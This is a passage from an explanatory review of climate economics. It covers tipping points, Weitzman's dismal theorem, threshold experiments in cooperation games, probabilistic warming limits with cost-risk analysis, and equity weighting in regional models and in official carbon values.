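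Nordhaus also replaced the damage estimate for Greenland with a hard limit, requiring that at least 10%, 50% or 90% of the present ice volume remain. In most runs the best policy already met the limit. The 90% limit was binding in four runs, where it raised the social cost of carbon by 6% to 175% compared with using the damage estimate.

He had to forbid net carbon removal after 2200, because otherwise the best policy was for later generations to remove enough carbon to keep the ice sheet at its current size. That plan is sensible if people in 2300 have the technology and the will, but it makes the safety of the ice sheet depend on decisions that nobody alive today can ensure.

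A supporter of guardrails would say that 7 metres of sea-level rise is the kind of harm a limit should prevent, and that it looks small only because of the discount rate. That is right about the discount rate, so the study is little evidence about whether Greenland matters. It shows that permanent damage does not produce a hard limit in DICE unless it also comes quickly. Cai and colleagues found the same in earlier work, where a 2.5% loss that took five years to arrive raised the social cost of carbon much more than a 25% loss that took 500 years.

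Melting of the Antarctic Ice Sheet has a somewhat larger effect. *Economic impacts of melting of the Antarctic Ice Sheet* (Dietz and Koninx, 2022) estimates that it adds 7% to the social cost of carbon on average, with a small chance of a very large increase. Well-planned coastal adaptation would cut the total cost of the melting to roughly a tenth.

### Eight tipping points and a dispute

In *Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system* (2021), Dietz, Rising and colleagues found 52 studies that put a tipping point into an economic model. Only 21 had a realistic physical basis. The researchers rebuilt the tipping points from this literature in one model and ran it 10,000 times with different parameters. Eight tipping points together raised the social cost of carbon by about 25%, from $52 to $65 a tonne.

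Methane escaping from the seabed added 13%, more than half of the increase, and thawing permafrost added 8%. With other published estimates of how much methane would escape, the seabed figure ranges from 4% to 49%. When the researchers varied all the uncertain inputs at once, the average increase was 43%, and the social cost of carbon at least doubled in about a tenth of the runs.

At 3°C of warming, tipping points reduced consumption by about 1%, the same amount that DICE-2023 allows for them. At 6°C, they reduced it by 1.4%. Keen, Lenton and colleagues disputed the 6°C figure in *Estimates of economic and environmental damages from tipping points cannot be reconciled* (2022). They pointed out that the Earth was last 6°C warmer about 40 million years ago, and called it inconceivable that destroying critical parts of today's climate would cost so little. They also objected to representing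 tipping with a smooth quadratic curve.

In their reply to Keen and colleagues (2022), the researchers said that the 1.4% is only the extra damage from tipping, not the much larger total damage from 6°C of warming. They agreed that their estimates are probably too low, because the literature leaves out some tipping points, some links between them and many of their effects.

The reply clarifies what the number means but does not make it more believable as an estimate of what would happen at 6°C. Such estimates can leave out a lot. In the 2021 study, a slowdown of the Atlantic circulation lowers the social cost of carbon by 1.4%, because the model mainly includes the cooling, which offsets harmful warming in some countries. It omits changes in rain, wind and marine life. Cai and colleagues assumed that a collapse of the same circulation would be the most damaging of their five events, reducing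 output by 15%. Economists don't yet agree on whether this tipping point does net harm in their models, let alone whether the jump in damage is large enough to justify a limit.

### The dismal theorem

The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman questioned whether cost-benefit analysis can give an answer at all when a catastrophe is possible. He presented this argument, which he called the dismal theorem, in *On modeling and interpreting the economics of catastrophic climate change* (2009).

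The argument starts from the fact that nobody has observed a climate far hotter than today's, so the evidence can't rule out extreme outcomes. The probabilities then have a "fat tail", meaning that outcomes become less likely only slowly as they get worse. An extra dollar is also worth more in a disaster. In the usual welfare function with *η* at 2, someone whose consumption falls to a tenth of its normal level values an extra dollar 100 times as much as before, and that value rises without limit as consumption approaches zero.

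An analyst who wants to know what a guaranteed dollar in the future is worth has to multiply each value by its probability and add up the results. With invented probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

| Consumption falls to | Probability | Value of an extra dollar | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 of normal | 1% | $100 | $1 |
| 1/100 | 0.1% | $10,000 | $10 |
| 1/1,000 | 0.01% | $1,000,000 | $100 |

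Each row is a tenth as likely as the one above but adds ten times as much, so the total has no limit. Taken literally, this implies that society should give up almost all of its present consumption to guarantee a little more in the worst futures.

*An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (Nordhaus, 2009) replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many kinds of uncertainty don't meet. The probabilities must fall slowly enough as outcomes get worse. If each row in the table were a thousand times less likely than the one above, the contributions would be $1, 10 cents and 1 cent, and the total would be about $1.11. The value of an extra dollar must also rise without limit. People accept small risks of death every day for modest gains, which suggests that they put a finite value on avoiding even the worst outcomes.

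Nordhaus is right that the infinite result depends on these assumptions. But if we make the result finite by capping what an extra dollar can be worth, it depends almost entirely on the cap, which nobody can observe. In the example, the total is about $12 if an extra dollar is never worth more than $10,000, however bad things get, and about $122 if the cap is $1 million. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular mathematics.

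The argument is a good reason to distrust a precise optimum and to pay for some insurance against extreme warming, but it is a poor basis for a particular limit because someone still has to decide how much protection is enough. If the tail is fat enough to make the expected loss infinite at 3°C, it may also do so at 1.5°C, and the same reasoning could require unlimited spending on other possible catastrophes.

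### Can fear of a threshold hold an agreement together?

A threshold could be useful even if economists can't price it, because it might give countries a reason to cooperate. Barrett argues in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that when avoiding a known threshold is clearly worth the cost, the threat of catastrophe enforces the agreement, because a country that shirks would bring disaster on itself along with everyone else.

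Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this in a game with 400 students in Germany, without telling them it was about climate. Students played in groups of ten. Each could buy up to ten chips at 10 cents each and up to ten more at €1 each, and every chip bought paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Before buying, players proposed a group target and announced how many chips they would buy, but neither was binding.

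When the threshold was known, groups avoided the loss in 18 of 20 games. These included ten games in which the loss could be anywhere between €10 and €20. Both failures happened because one person contributed far less than promised.

In another 20 games, the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, and every group suffered the loss. In the ten of these games with a fixed €15 loss, players proposed an average target of 166 chips and pledged a total of about 158, but bought only 77. Cooperation collapsed when players were uncertain about the threshold, while uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be made no significant difference.

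The incentives explain why. An expensive chip costs its buyer €1 and returns 5 cents, a net cost of 95 cents. If the threshold could lie anywhere in a range of 100 chips, one more chip lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to the buyer and €1.50 to the ten players together, so the group gains from a purchase that no individual wants to make. If the range is only 10 chips wide, the same chip is worth €1.50 to its buyer alone. An individual gains from contributing when the range is narrower than 15/0.95, or about 16 chips.

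*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested this prediction with 500 students. When the threshold lay between 145 and 155 chips, four of ten groups bought enough to be completely safe, and the other six had at least a 30% chance of escaping. When it lay between 140 and 160, every group failed. Better science about tipping points might therefore not improve cooperation until the uncertainty becomes quite small, and then change behaviour abruptly.

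Real governments negotiate repeatedly, differ in wealth and can punish one another, so the exact dividing line has no direct counterpart in climate policy, but the basic incentive carries over. A negotiated 2°C limit does not deter shirking the way a known tipping point would, because nothing in particular happens at 2.01°C. Barrett and Dannenberg apply their model roughly to the planetary boundary for climate. If the threshold lay somewhere between 350 and 550 ppm, countries might agree that 350 ppm was best for everyone and still let the CO2 concentration rise above 550. They recommend adding penalties that don't depend on where a threshold lies, such as the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

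## The 2°C limit as a probability, and what happens when knowledge improves

Governments can limit emissions but can't control how strongly the climate responds. The main unknown is climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of the carbon dioxide concentration in the atmosphere. A stable concentration that would warm the world by 2°C if the sensitivity is 3°C would warm it by 3°C if the sensitivity is 4.5°C.

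Nobody has found a firm upper bound on climate sensitivity, so no realistic emissions path is certain to stay below 2°C. *Cost Risk Analysis* (Held, 2020) concludes that a temperature limit needs a probability, such as a 66% chance of staying below 2°C. Cost-effectiveness analysis then looks for the cheapest policy that meets the limit with at least that probability.

### Who chose 66%

The Paris Agreement does not give a probability for staying within its temperature limits. *Operationalizing climate targets under learning* (Neubersch, Held and Otto, 2014) takes its probability from a 2011 UN decision, which referred to emissions paths with a "likely" chance of holding warming below 2°C or 1.5°C. The IPCC defines "likely" as a probability of at least 66%. The 66% figure therefore comes from a convention for describing scientific confidence, and governments never negotiated it as an acceptable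 level of risk.

The probability matters as much as the temperature. In the model that Neubersch and colleagues used, a 2.5°C limit with 66% probability leads to the same policy as a 2°C limit with 42% probability. A government could therefore keep the 2°C limit that voters know and still relax its policy by the equivalent of half a degree, by lowering the probability from 66% to 42%. Under a 66% target, warming of 2.1°C also counts the same as warming of 4°C, since both are failures.

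Most studies find the best emissions path for each possible version of the climate, as if that version were known to be true, and then report the range of paths. Gasser, Rezai and colleagues (2026), in *Negative emissions to mitigate Earth system risks*, instead looked for a single path that meets the target in a chosen share of 600 equally likely versions. For a 2°C limit with 50% confidence, this path reaches net zero three years before the median of the separate paths, and its carbon price in 2030 is 8% higher. For 1.5°C, it reaches net zero 35 years earlier and the price is 64% higher. No path in their model stays below 1.5°C with 95% confidence.

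Meeting a limit with high probability costs less where scientists understand the physics well. In the same comparison, limiting ocean acidification with 95% confidence raises the 2030 carbon price by only 4%, while keeping the thaw of frozen soil carbon below 30% with 66% confidence raises it by 138%.

Gasser and colleagues also criticize how modellers prepare scenarios for the IPCC. The modellers usually fit a scenario to a fixed carbon budget, then use a separate climate model to estimate the probability of meeting the temperature limit. Because they don't use that estimate to adjust the scenario, it may miss the probability it was meant to achieve.

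### When learning makes the planner worse off

A probabilistic limit causes problems when scientists may learn more about the climate. Suppose climate sensitivity has a 70% chance of being low and a 30% chance of being high. A moderate policy costs 1 unit and keeps warming below 2°C only if sensitivity is low, so it meets the target of at least a 66% chance of staying below 2°C.

Suppose the planner will learn the true sensitivity before choosing. If it is low, the moderate policy still works and costs 1. If it is high, that policy is certain to fail, and the planner has to adopt a stricter one that costs 5. The expected cost is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.2. Learning more than doubles the expected cost, so the planner would pay up to 1.2 to avoid learning the sensitivity.

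The problem is worse if no policy can keep warming below 2°C when climate sensitivity is high. Before the planner learns the sensitivity, the target is achievable because the rule allows warming to exceed 2°C in 30% of cases. If the planner then learns that sensitivity is high, every policy breaks the rule, and the method no longer gives any recommendation.

Matthias Schmidt, Alexander Lorenz, Hermann Held and Elmar Kriegler described both problems for climate targets in 2011. In his doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty & Learning in Global Climate Analysis* (2011), which includes the article as a chapter, Lorenz explains why the result is so odd. Learning normally can't harm someone who decides alone, because they can ignore new information and stick to the old plan. Here the planner is not allowed to ignore it, because the old plan no longer has a 66% chance of success. R. A. Blau had found the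 same flaw in this type of calculation in 1974.

To avoid this, the planner could apply the 66% requirement to the whole plan in advance, spending 1 if the sensitivity is low and nothing if it is high. This still meets the limit in 70% of cases, at an expected cost of 0.7. But it means making no effort to limit warming when the danger is greatest, which few supporters of a 2°C limit would accept. Neubersch and colleagues note that some researchers avoid the second problem by leaving out very high sensitivities, which makes the limit achievable only in the calculation.

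Held reports another objection, from an anonymous reviewer, that cost-effectiveness analysis leaves out the benefit of staying below the limit, so perhaps nobody should use it to value information. The reviewer correctly identifies the cause. In the example, the cost rises from 1 to 2.2 while the chance of exceeding 2°C falls from 30% to zero, but the calculation doesn't count that reduction as a benefit. Still, governments have to decide how much to spend on climate research, and the method can't help them do so.

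### A penalty in place of the limit

Schmidt and colleagues proposed cost-risk analysis, which replaces the hard limit with a penalty for the risk of exceeding it. The planner minimizes the cost of cutting emissions plus the risk multiplied by a weight, *β*. Staying below 2°C carries no penalty, so the method doesn't need a damage estimate. Because the planner can trade cost against risk, there is always a best policy, and free information can't make the planner worse off.

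They measured the risk by the probability of exceeding the limit. Neubersch and colleagues put this version into a model of the energy system and the economy, and found that the planner sometimes abandoned emission cuts altogether after bad news. Adding a third policy and some invented temperatures to the earlier example shows why.

| Policy | Cost | Excess over 2°C if sensitivity is low | Excess over 2°C if sensitivity is high |
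|---|---|---|---|
| No cuts | 0 | 1°C | 2°C |
| Moderate cuts | 1 | 0°C | 1°C |
| Deep cuts | 5 | 0°C | 0°C |

Suppose the planner applies a penalty of 3 if warming exceeds the limit, however large the excess. Before the planner learns the climate sensitivity, moderate cuts are best, with an expected cost of 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.9. If the sensitivity proves to be high, deep cuts cost 5, moderate cuts cost 1 + 3 = 4, and doing nothing costs only the penalty of 3, so the planner does nothing.

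Neubersch and colleagues ruled this out with what they call the Axiom of Sacrifice Inhibition. If society has already emitted more than its best carbon budget, the new budget should exceed the old one by only that amount. To guarantee this, the penalty has to keep rising at least in proportion to the excess warming. They chose the simplest such penalty, a straight line, so that welfare in each year is:

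*U* − *β* × (*T* − 2) if warming *T* is above 2°C, and *U* otherwise

Here *U* is the value of that year's consumption. The planner averages over the possible climates and discounts later years as usual.

With a penalty of 8 per degree, moderate cuts are still the best choice before learning, at a total of 1 + 0.3 × 8 = 3.4. After learning, the planner makes moderate cuts if the sensitivity is low and deep cuts if it is high, for an expected total of 2.2. These are the same actions as under the 66% rule, but learning now saves 1.2 instead of costing 1.2, because the total includes the penalty for overshoot, which was not counted under the rule. If the sensitivity is high and deep cuts are impossible, the planner still makes moderate cuts, because the total is 9 with them and 16 with no cuts.

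To match the original target, Neubersch and colleagues adjusted the weight *β* until the best policy had a 66% chance of staying below 2°C, assuming that nobody would learn anything new. They then kept *β* fixed when they let knowledge improve. This resembles the earlier conversion of a limit into a price per degree, except that the price applies only above the limit.

A weight obtained this way describes how much a target's supporters seem to care about exceeding it. It isn't evidence that they are right to care that much, and Neubersch and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't give a target a more objective basis.

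### What better knowledge is worth

Neubersch and colleagues calculated that learning the exact climate sensitivity in 2015 instead of 2075 would be worth between 0.15% and 0.66% of consumption every year, depending on the discount rate and risk aversion. The top of that range is about a third of the cost of cutting emissions. Held suggests on this basis that the world may be spending too little on climate research.

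The gain has two sources. If the sensitivity turns out to be low, the world can emit more and save money. If it is high, the world can cut emissions faster and exceed the limit by less. Most of the value comes from the money saved when the target is strict, whereas nearly all of it comes from avoiding the penalty when the target is lax. The value under a lax target therefore depends on the weight given to that penalty, which nobody can observe.

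Information is worth much more if it comes early, because emission cuts made while waiting for it may prove unnecessary, and carbon dioxide already in the air is hard to remove. A delay of about 5 to 15 years, depending on the discount rate, halves the information's value.

These figures are upper bounds because they assume that scientists learn the climate sensitivity exactly and all at once. Gasser and colleagues point out that the estimated range has narrowed little over six IPCC reports, and that if the world does limit warming, the climate signal may stay too weak to reveal the true value. They therefore recommend planning as if scientists will learn nothing more about the sensitivity, and revising the plan if they do learn more.

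The prospect of learning has little effect on early policy. In Neubersch and colleagues' model, cost-risk analysis and cost-effectiveness analysis recommend similar policies until 2050. They diverge later because the cost-effective planner returns to fossil fuels to keep the temperature from falling below the limit. Cutting emissions costs 1.3% of consumption under cost-effectiveness analysis and 1.5% under cost-risk analysis.

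Even this later difference was mostly due to an outdated climate model, essentially the one Petschel-Held and colleagues had used for the German council's window. In that model, temperatures fall too readily once emissions drop, which allows more emissions. Avakumović (2025), in *Beyond Cost-risk Analysis*, replaced it with a version of FAIR, and the emissions from the two methods then differed by at most 1.3%. So the hundreds of existing cost-effectiveness scenarios for 2°C are still useful, even though the method behind them handles learning badly.

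### Does the shape of the penalty matter?

Held prefers a linear penalty because it is the mildest one that satisfies the axiom. A penalty that grows with the square of the excess would also satisfy it. Someone who thinks 4°C is far more than twice as bad as 3°C would choose a steeper curve.

Held shows that, without learning, the shape of the penalty makes no difference to the policy if the important decisions come well before temperatures peak and the later temperature depends only on cumulative emissions. Under these simplifying assumptions, calibration fixes the total carbon the world can emit. Since the penalty depends only on that total, the cheapest way to spread the emissions over time is the same for every shape.

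Once learning is possible, the shape of the penalty could matter, because the planner applies the same weight to new circumstances. Neubersch and colleagues tested penalties ranging from linear to the fourth power of the excess, and the value of learning changed by no more than 6%. This is reassuring, but they tested one quantity in one model.

Held describes a study in which he, Roman Roth and Delf Neubersch kept the weight fixed while governments started climate policy later and later. The cost of cutting emissions fell because the planner accepted more warming. Delaying until mid-century made the climate risk three to four times as large. Under a hard limit, delay instead raises the cost until the limit becomes impossible to meet.

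If the weight stays fixed, society is willing to pay as much per degree as before, but the chance of staying below 2°C drops under 66%. Recalibrating the weight restores the 66% at a higher cost. Supporters of guardrails may reasonably object to keeping the weight fixed, because it lets a government that has wasted 20 years aim for a weaker target. But when the original probability is no longer achievable, only the fixed weight can still be used to choose a policy.

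### Extreme sensitivities

Cost-risk analysis averages over possible climates, so Weitzman's dismal theorem might apply to it. If it does, a remote chance of extreme warming dominates the result. Held examined a widely used distribution in which the probability density falls with the square of the climate sensitivity. With a linear penalty, sensitivities between 10°C and 20°C then add as much to the expected harm from another tonne of emissions as those between 20°C and 40°C, or between 40°C and 80°C. Each further doubling adds the same amount again, so the total has no limit.

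Calibration can cancel this out by shrinking *β* towards zero, so the planner still arrives at a 66% chance of staying below 2°C. But suppose scientists later rule out the most extreme sensitivities, which were already very unlikely, and learn nothing else. The expected harm is then finite, but the weight *β* is still practically zero, so the planner stops cutting emissions.

Held offers two remedies. The first is to stop increasing the penalty above 5°C of warming. He chose 5°C because the last ice age was about that much colder than the pre-industrial climate, but people have never lived through warming of that size. In a simple test, he then removed the extreme sensitivities and kept the weight fixed. The level of warming that the world had a two-thirds chance of staying below fell only from 2°C to 1.95°C.

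The second remedy uses Weitzman's argument that the stable pre-industrial climate rules out the feedbacks that produce the most extreme sensitivities. The probability of those sensitivities should therefore fall faster than the original distribution implies. The expected harm is then finite without a cap, and the same test gives 1.996°C. Held prefers the cap because the second remedy may fail with a steeper penalty.

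The cap brings back some of the old problem, since a planner who expects more than 5°C of warming has no reason to prevent another degree. It is also a third number to choose, after 2°C and 66%. But the calibration ties the policy to the original target, so this cap has much less influence than the one in Weitzman's argument, where capping the value of an extra dollar determined almost the whole result.

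### How much of the limit do known damages explain?

Cost-risk analysis treats all the harm from climate change as unknown, which becomes less reasonable as damage estimates improve. Held proposed adding the known damages to the calculation and reducing the penalty accordingly. The University of Hamburg's *New Study Combines Target and Cost-Risk Trade-off based Approaches for Decision Making* (2026) explains that Vito Avakumović and Benjamin Blanz were the first to apply this method, which they call cost-benefit-risk analysis.

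In his thesis, Avakumović made a new estimate of how much heat reduces labour productivity and took the effects of warming on crop yields and death rates from recent studies. He then used a model of the world economy with 60 regions to calculate the resulting loss of output. At *T*°C of warming, the loss is 0.772*T*² + 0.301*T* percent, or about 3.7% at 2°C and 7.9% at 3°C. He and Blanz added this damage function to an energy and economy model with 20 equally likely climate sensitivities.

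They first left out the damages and found the penalty weight that keeps warming below 2°C in 13 of the 20 cases, or 65%. When they included the damages, which already give the planner a reason to cut emissions, 42% of the original weight was enough. They conclude that the three kinds of damage explain 58% of the risk captured by the 2°C limit.

The remaining 42% stands for everything else that would justify the limit. This includes harms the damage function leaves out, such as rising seas, lost species and tipping points, and any extra caution about unforeseen harms. The 42% is a residual rather than a direct measurement of these harms, so it also includes errors in the estimates of damage and of the cost of cutting emissions.

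In the two-curve example, allowing warming beyond 2°C would save 4% of output per degree in the cost of cutting emissions. The damage avoided by stopping at 2°C equals 1.4% of output per degree, or 35% of those savings. If cutting emissions cost half as much, the same damage would equal 70%. The share can therefore change even if scientists learn nothing new about the harm.

Avakumović and Blanz also looked for a damage function that reaches the target without any penalty, and found 0.896*T*² percent. A planner responds to how fast damage rises, which at 3°C is 5.4% of output per degree for this function and 4.9% for the three measured damages. By that comparison, the measured damages are only about 8% too low, so the 42% does not mean that nearly half the damage is missing. The penalty's effect is also far from proportional to its weight. Cutting the weight from 100% to 30% raises cumulative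 emissions by just over 100 billion tonnes of carbon, while removing the last 30% adds more than 200 billion.

The University of Hamburg also reports that uncertainty about climate sensitivity affects the policy recommendations much more than uncertainty about damage does. The published results support only the narrower claim that, for any given policy, the final temperature depends much more on the sensitivity than on the penalty weight. But the planner has to choose one emissions path for all 20 sensitivities, and changing the weight moves that path by more than 300 billion tonnes. When van der Wijst and colleagues compared influences on the optimal temperature, the damage function mattered far more than the climate response.

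With Howard and Sterner's damage estimate (about 9% of output at 3°C), the planner needs no penalty. Warming then has a 65% chance of staying below roughly 1.8°C, so the 2°C limit no longer affects the decision. Avakumović asks whether governments should have chosen a stricter limit from the start, given that just three kinds of damage explain so much of the current limit. If his damage and cost estimates are right, they probably should have, because adding the missing harms would push the best policy further below 2°C. But accepting that argument means using cost-benefit analysis to set the limit.

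## Rich and poor regions: how weighting changes the optimal warming

DICE treats the world as a single economy with one optimal temperature. A 3% loss of world output could mean that everyone loses 3% of their income, or that the rich lose almost nothing while the poorest lose half of what they have. DICE gives the same optimal temperature in both cases.

### RICE and Negishi weights

RICE, the Regional Integrated model of Climate and the Economy, is the regional version of DICE. Nordhaus and Yang (1996) divided the world into ten regions with different incomes, emissions and damage in *A Regional Dynamic General-Equilibrium Model of Alternative Climate-Change Strategies*. They found that high-income countries may be the main losers when the world cooperates to cut emissions. Later versions have 12 regions. Nordhaus (2011) used one of them in *Estimates of the Social Cost of Carbon* and estimated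 that China bears a quarter of the harm from an extra tonne of carbon dioxide and the United States just under a tenth. Russia bears the least and may gain from modest warming.

To find a single best policy, the model must add up the welfare of all regions. The usual welfare function values an extra dollar more when it goes to a poorer person. A planner who could move money freely would therefore move it from rich regions to poor ones until incomes were equal. Modellers considered this politically unrealistic. Stanton (2010), in *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models*, quotes one group who feared that climate change "would be drowned by the vastly larger problem of underdevelopment".

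They prevented it with Negishi weights, named after the economist Takashi Negishi, who proved in 1960 that maximizing a suitably weighted sum of people's welfare gives the same result as a competitive market. Each region's weight is the inverse of what an extra dollar adds to welfare there. If a dollar adds 15 times as much welfare in a poor region as in a rich one, the model multiplies the rich region's welfare by 15. A dollar then counts the same everywhere, so moving money between regions brings no gain. The best carbon price is also the same everywhere, which cuts emissions at the lowest total cost in dollars.

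Stanton objects that the weights "freeze" the current distribution of income between regions. Poor regions can still catch up in RICE through their own growth, but the planner has no reason to care whether a given loss falls on them or on rich regions. She also points out that the model is inconsistent. It discounts future losses partly because later generations will be richer and value a dollar less, but it does not apply the same reasoning to an American and an African alive today.

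Nordhaus has defended the method as a way to simulate markets. Lang (2025), in *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World*, quotes him as writing that if the distribution of income is unacceptable, the maximization is "purely algorithmic" and has no compelling ethical force. That is a fair defence of RICE as a simulation, but it means giving up the claim that the resulting temperature is best for the world. Modellers can also rule out unrealistic transfers without the weights, by forbidding transfers directly and keeping the ordinary welfare function, as Lang does.

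### Computing an equity weight

An equity weight counts a dollar of loss for more when it falls on a poorer person:

weight = (reference income / the person's income)^*η*

Here *η* is the elasticity from the Ramsey rule. If the reference income is $45,000 and a person earns $3,000, the ratio is 15. Each dollar that person loses then counts as $15 when *η* is 1, about $58 (15^1.5) when *η* is 1.5, and $225 when *η* is 2.

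Changing the reference income is like changing the unit of measurement, and it doesn't affect a decision as long as the analyst weights costs and benefits in the same way. With $3,000 as the reference and *η* at 1, the poorer person's dollar counts as $1 and the richer person's as about 7 cents, but the ratio is still 15.

By contrast, Lang calculates that in 2025 the Negishi weight on American welfare in RICE is about 70 times the weight on African welfare.

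### Weighting can raise or lower the carbon price

Counting the poor for more may not justify stricter climate policy, because poor people also bear some of the cost of cutting emissions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that raising the world carbon price slightly would cost $100 million and prevent $100 million of damage. A planner who counts every dollar equally is indifferent. The table applies a weight of 15 to the poor region and 1 to the rich one.

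| Poor region's share of the cost | Poor region's share of the benefit | Weighted cost ($ million) | Weighted benefit ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 520 | 800 |
| 50% | 30% | 800 | 520 |

In the first row the planner should raise the price, and in the second row the planner should lower it.

Lang shows that, in general, with one carbon price and no transfers, weighting raises the price if the poor region gains relatively more from extra cuts than it pays for them. In his two-region example, people in the North are 3.2 times as rich as people in the South, and the South has 3.7 times as many people. With *η* at 1.5, the weighted price is 57% higher than the unweighted one if both damage and the cost of further cuts rise twice as steeply in the South, relative to the size of its economy. It is 36% lower if both rise half as steeply there. A steep cost curve protects the South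 because the South then makes fewer of the extra cuts. Fast population growth in the South raises the weighted price because more people will be there when the damage occurs. Fast economic growth there tends to lower it because the victims will be less poor.

Lang then ran the 2010 version of RICE with three sets of rules.

| Rules | Carbon price in 2025 ($ per tonne) | Peak warming, time preference 1.5% | Peak warming, time preference 0.1% |
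|---|---|---|---|
| Negishi weights | 25 | 3.00°C | 1.84°C |
| Equal weights, one world price | 29 | 2.93°C | 1.73°C |
| Equal weights, regional prices | 5 (Africa) to 338 (United States) | 2.60°C | 1.59°C |

(The prices are for a time preference of 1.5%.)

Replacing the Negishi weights lowers peak warming by only 0.07°C if every region must charge the same carbon price. Letting prices differ has a much larger effect. Rich regions then cut emissions so much more that the world total falls by 21%, even though the three poorest regions emit more than before. Discounting still matters more than either change.

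The small effect under a single price comes almost entirely from Africa. When Lang gave Africa the same temperature damage function as the United States, peak warming returned to 3.00°C. The result therefore depends on one region's damage estimate, and in 1996 Nordhaus and Yang called the distribution of damage across countries "highly conjectural".

One drawback of the regional prices is that an American company would pay up to $338 to prevent a tonne of emissions that someone in India could prevent for about $10. If Americans paid for cuts in India instead, both countries could be better off, but Lang's model rules out such payments. Factories might also move to places with lower carbon prices, though Lang notes that border charges could prevent this.

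Nordhaus's 2011 paper found that equity weighting tends to reduce the social cost of carbon. This doesn't necessarily contradict Lang, who compared optimal policies rather than the value of one extra tonne. The choice of reference income may also explain part of the difference, since a weighted value is smaller when stated in a poorer person's dollars.

### Rich and poor people in the same region

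A region's average income doesn't show how poor its poorest people are. Dennig, Budolfson and colleagues (2015), in *Inequality, climate impacts on the future poor, and carbon prices*, split each of the 12 RICE regions into five income groups. They kept Nordhaus's values for time preference (1.5%) and *η* (2) and varied only the distribution of damage among the groups.

They illustrate this with two groups of equal size, one earning $4,000 and the other $40,000, that together lose $2,200. The last column of the table shows the resulting welfare loss with *η* = 2.

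| How damage falls | Poorer group loses | Richer group loses | Loss of welfare (first row = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to income | $200 (5%) | $2,000 (5%) | 1 |
| Equally | $1,100 (27.5%) | $1,100 (2.75%) | 6.6 |
| In inverse proportion to income | $2,000 (50%) | $200 (0.5%) | 17 |

When damage is proportional to income, the full model gives almost the same carbon price as RICE without income groups. *The comparative importance for optimal climate policy of discounting, inequalities and catastrophes*, a later study with the same model, confirms that inequality within regions hardly matters if both damage and the cost of emission cuts are proportional to income. But when damage is inversely proportional to income, the optimal price is about as high as RICE gives with the Stern Review's much lower discounting. In that case, the poorest fifth of Africans would see no growth in consumption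 under the policy that is optimal in ordinary RICE.

Dennig and colleagues also asked whether redistribution could replace the extra emission cuts. If damage fell equally on all income groups, bringing the optimal carbon price back down to the ordinary RICE level would take a 65% tax on consumption in every region, with the revenue shared equally. No transfer from the four richest regions to the other eight lowered the price that far, because the money went to rich and poor residents alike.

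Little is known about how damage is distributed between rich and poor. Dennig and colleagues cite a study of tropical storms that puts the distribution between the first two rows of the table, and say that the poor probably lose a larger share of their income than the rich do. The most extreme case, which produces the most striking results, is therefore better read as a possibility to guard against than as an estimate of the actual distribution.

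The optimal temperature also depends on who pays to cut emissions. Poor households often spend a larger share of their budget on energy, and if they pay more than their share of the cost of cutting emissions, the optimal policy is weaker. A government can influence who pays through how it uses carbon tax revenue, so the optimal temperature depends partly on tax policy.

### Unequal losses below 2°C

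In *Persistent inequality in economically optimal climate policies*, Gazzotti, Emmerling and colleagues (2021) built a model with 57 countries and regions, using Burke, Hsiang and Miguel's estimates of how temperature affects growth. When countries cooperate, optimal warming in 2100 is 1.80°C, with a range of 1.53–2.31°C across assumptions. When each country considers only its own interests, warming reaches about 3°C.

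Even under the cooperative optimum, outcomes are very unequal. The poorest countries lose more than 20% of their output over the century, in present value. In 2100, the ratio between the incomes of the richest and poorest tenths of the world's population, comparing countries rather than individuals, is 117% higher than it would be without climate change. The ratio still falls over time because poor countries grow faster, but it falls much less than it would without climate change.

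Putting more weight on equality changes which countries cut emissions, but it barely changes the temperature or the damage. Emission cuts alone can't protect hot countries, because much of the harm comes from warming already under way and, in these estimates, those countries are already well above the temperature at which economies do best.

The size of these losses is disputed. Agarwala and Tol (2026) argue in *Liabilities for the social cost of carbon* that the model by Burke and colleagues is misspecified and overstates damage in hot countries. Gazzotti and colleagues also found that poor countries lose more when they used other damage estimates, so that finding is more reliable than the 20% figure.

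### Weights in official carbon values

Britain's first official social cost of carbon, from 2002, used equity weights, as do Germany's current values. Germany uses German income as the reference, which probably helps explain why its damage-based values for 2050 are so much higher than Britain's target-based ones.

In November 2023, the White House budget office revised Circular A-4, its guidance on cost-benefit analysis, to allow weighting. Weighting was optional, but agencies that used it had to apply it to all costs and benefits. The guidance suggested an *η* of 1.4, so a dollar lost by someone with half the median American income would count as 2^1.4, or about $2.64.

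Prest, Rennels and colleagues (2024) applied this weighting to the world with GIVE, one of the three models behind the Environmental Protection Agency's value of $190 a tonne. The median American income is above that of roughly 90% of the world's people, so nearly all climate damage gets a weight above 1. Weighting raised the social cost of carbon almost eightfold. It was more than $1,300 a tonne with a time preference of 0.1%, and $400 even at 1.5%.

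A serious objection to using such a value is that giving money to people in poor countries could help them more than cutting emissions. Suppose an American company spends $1,000 to prevent a tonne of emissions, which spares people in poor countries $190 of losses. They would be far better off with the $1,000, so the weights that justify the emission cut justify sending the money even more strongly. Supporters can reply that nobody is offering to send it, and that the weighted value is the right one to use if the choice is between cutting emissions and doing nothing. This reply is weaker when a government has money for both climate policy and foreign aid.

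On 31 January 2025, President Trump ordered the budget office to revoke the 2023 guidance and restore the 2003 version. According to Agarwala and Tol, the EPA counted only damage within the United States during Trump's first term, which gave everyone else a weight of zero. Together with higher discount rates, this lowered the official value by about 90%.

### Who owes whom

The choice of weights also affects which countries owe compensation. Agarwala and Tol define a country's net liability as the harm its current emissions do to others minus the harm others' emissions do to it. This equals the country's share of emissions minus its share of damage, multiplied by the world's total damage. A country with 10% of emissions and 12% of damage is owed money.

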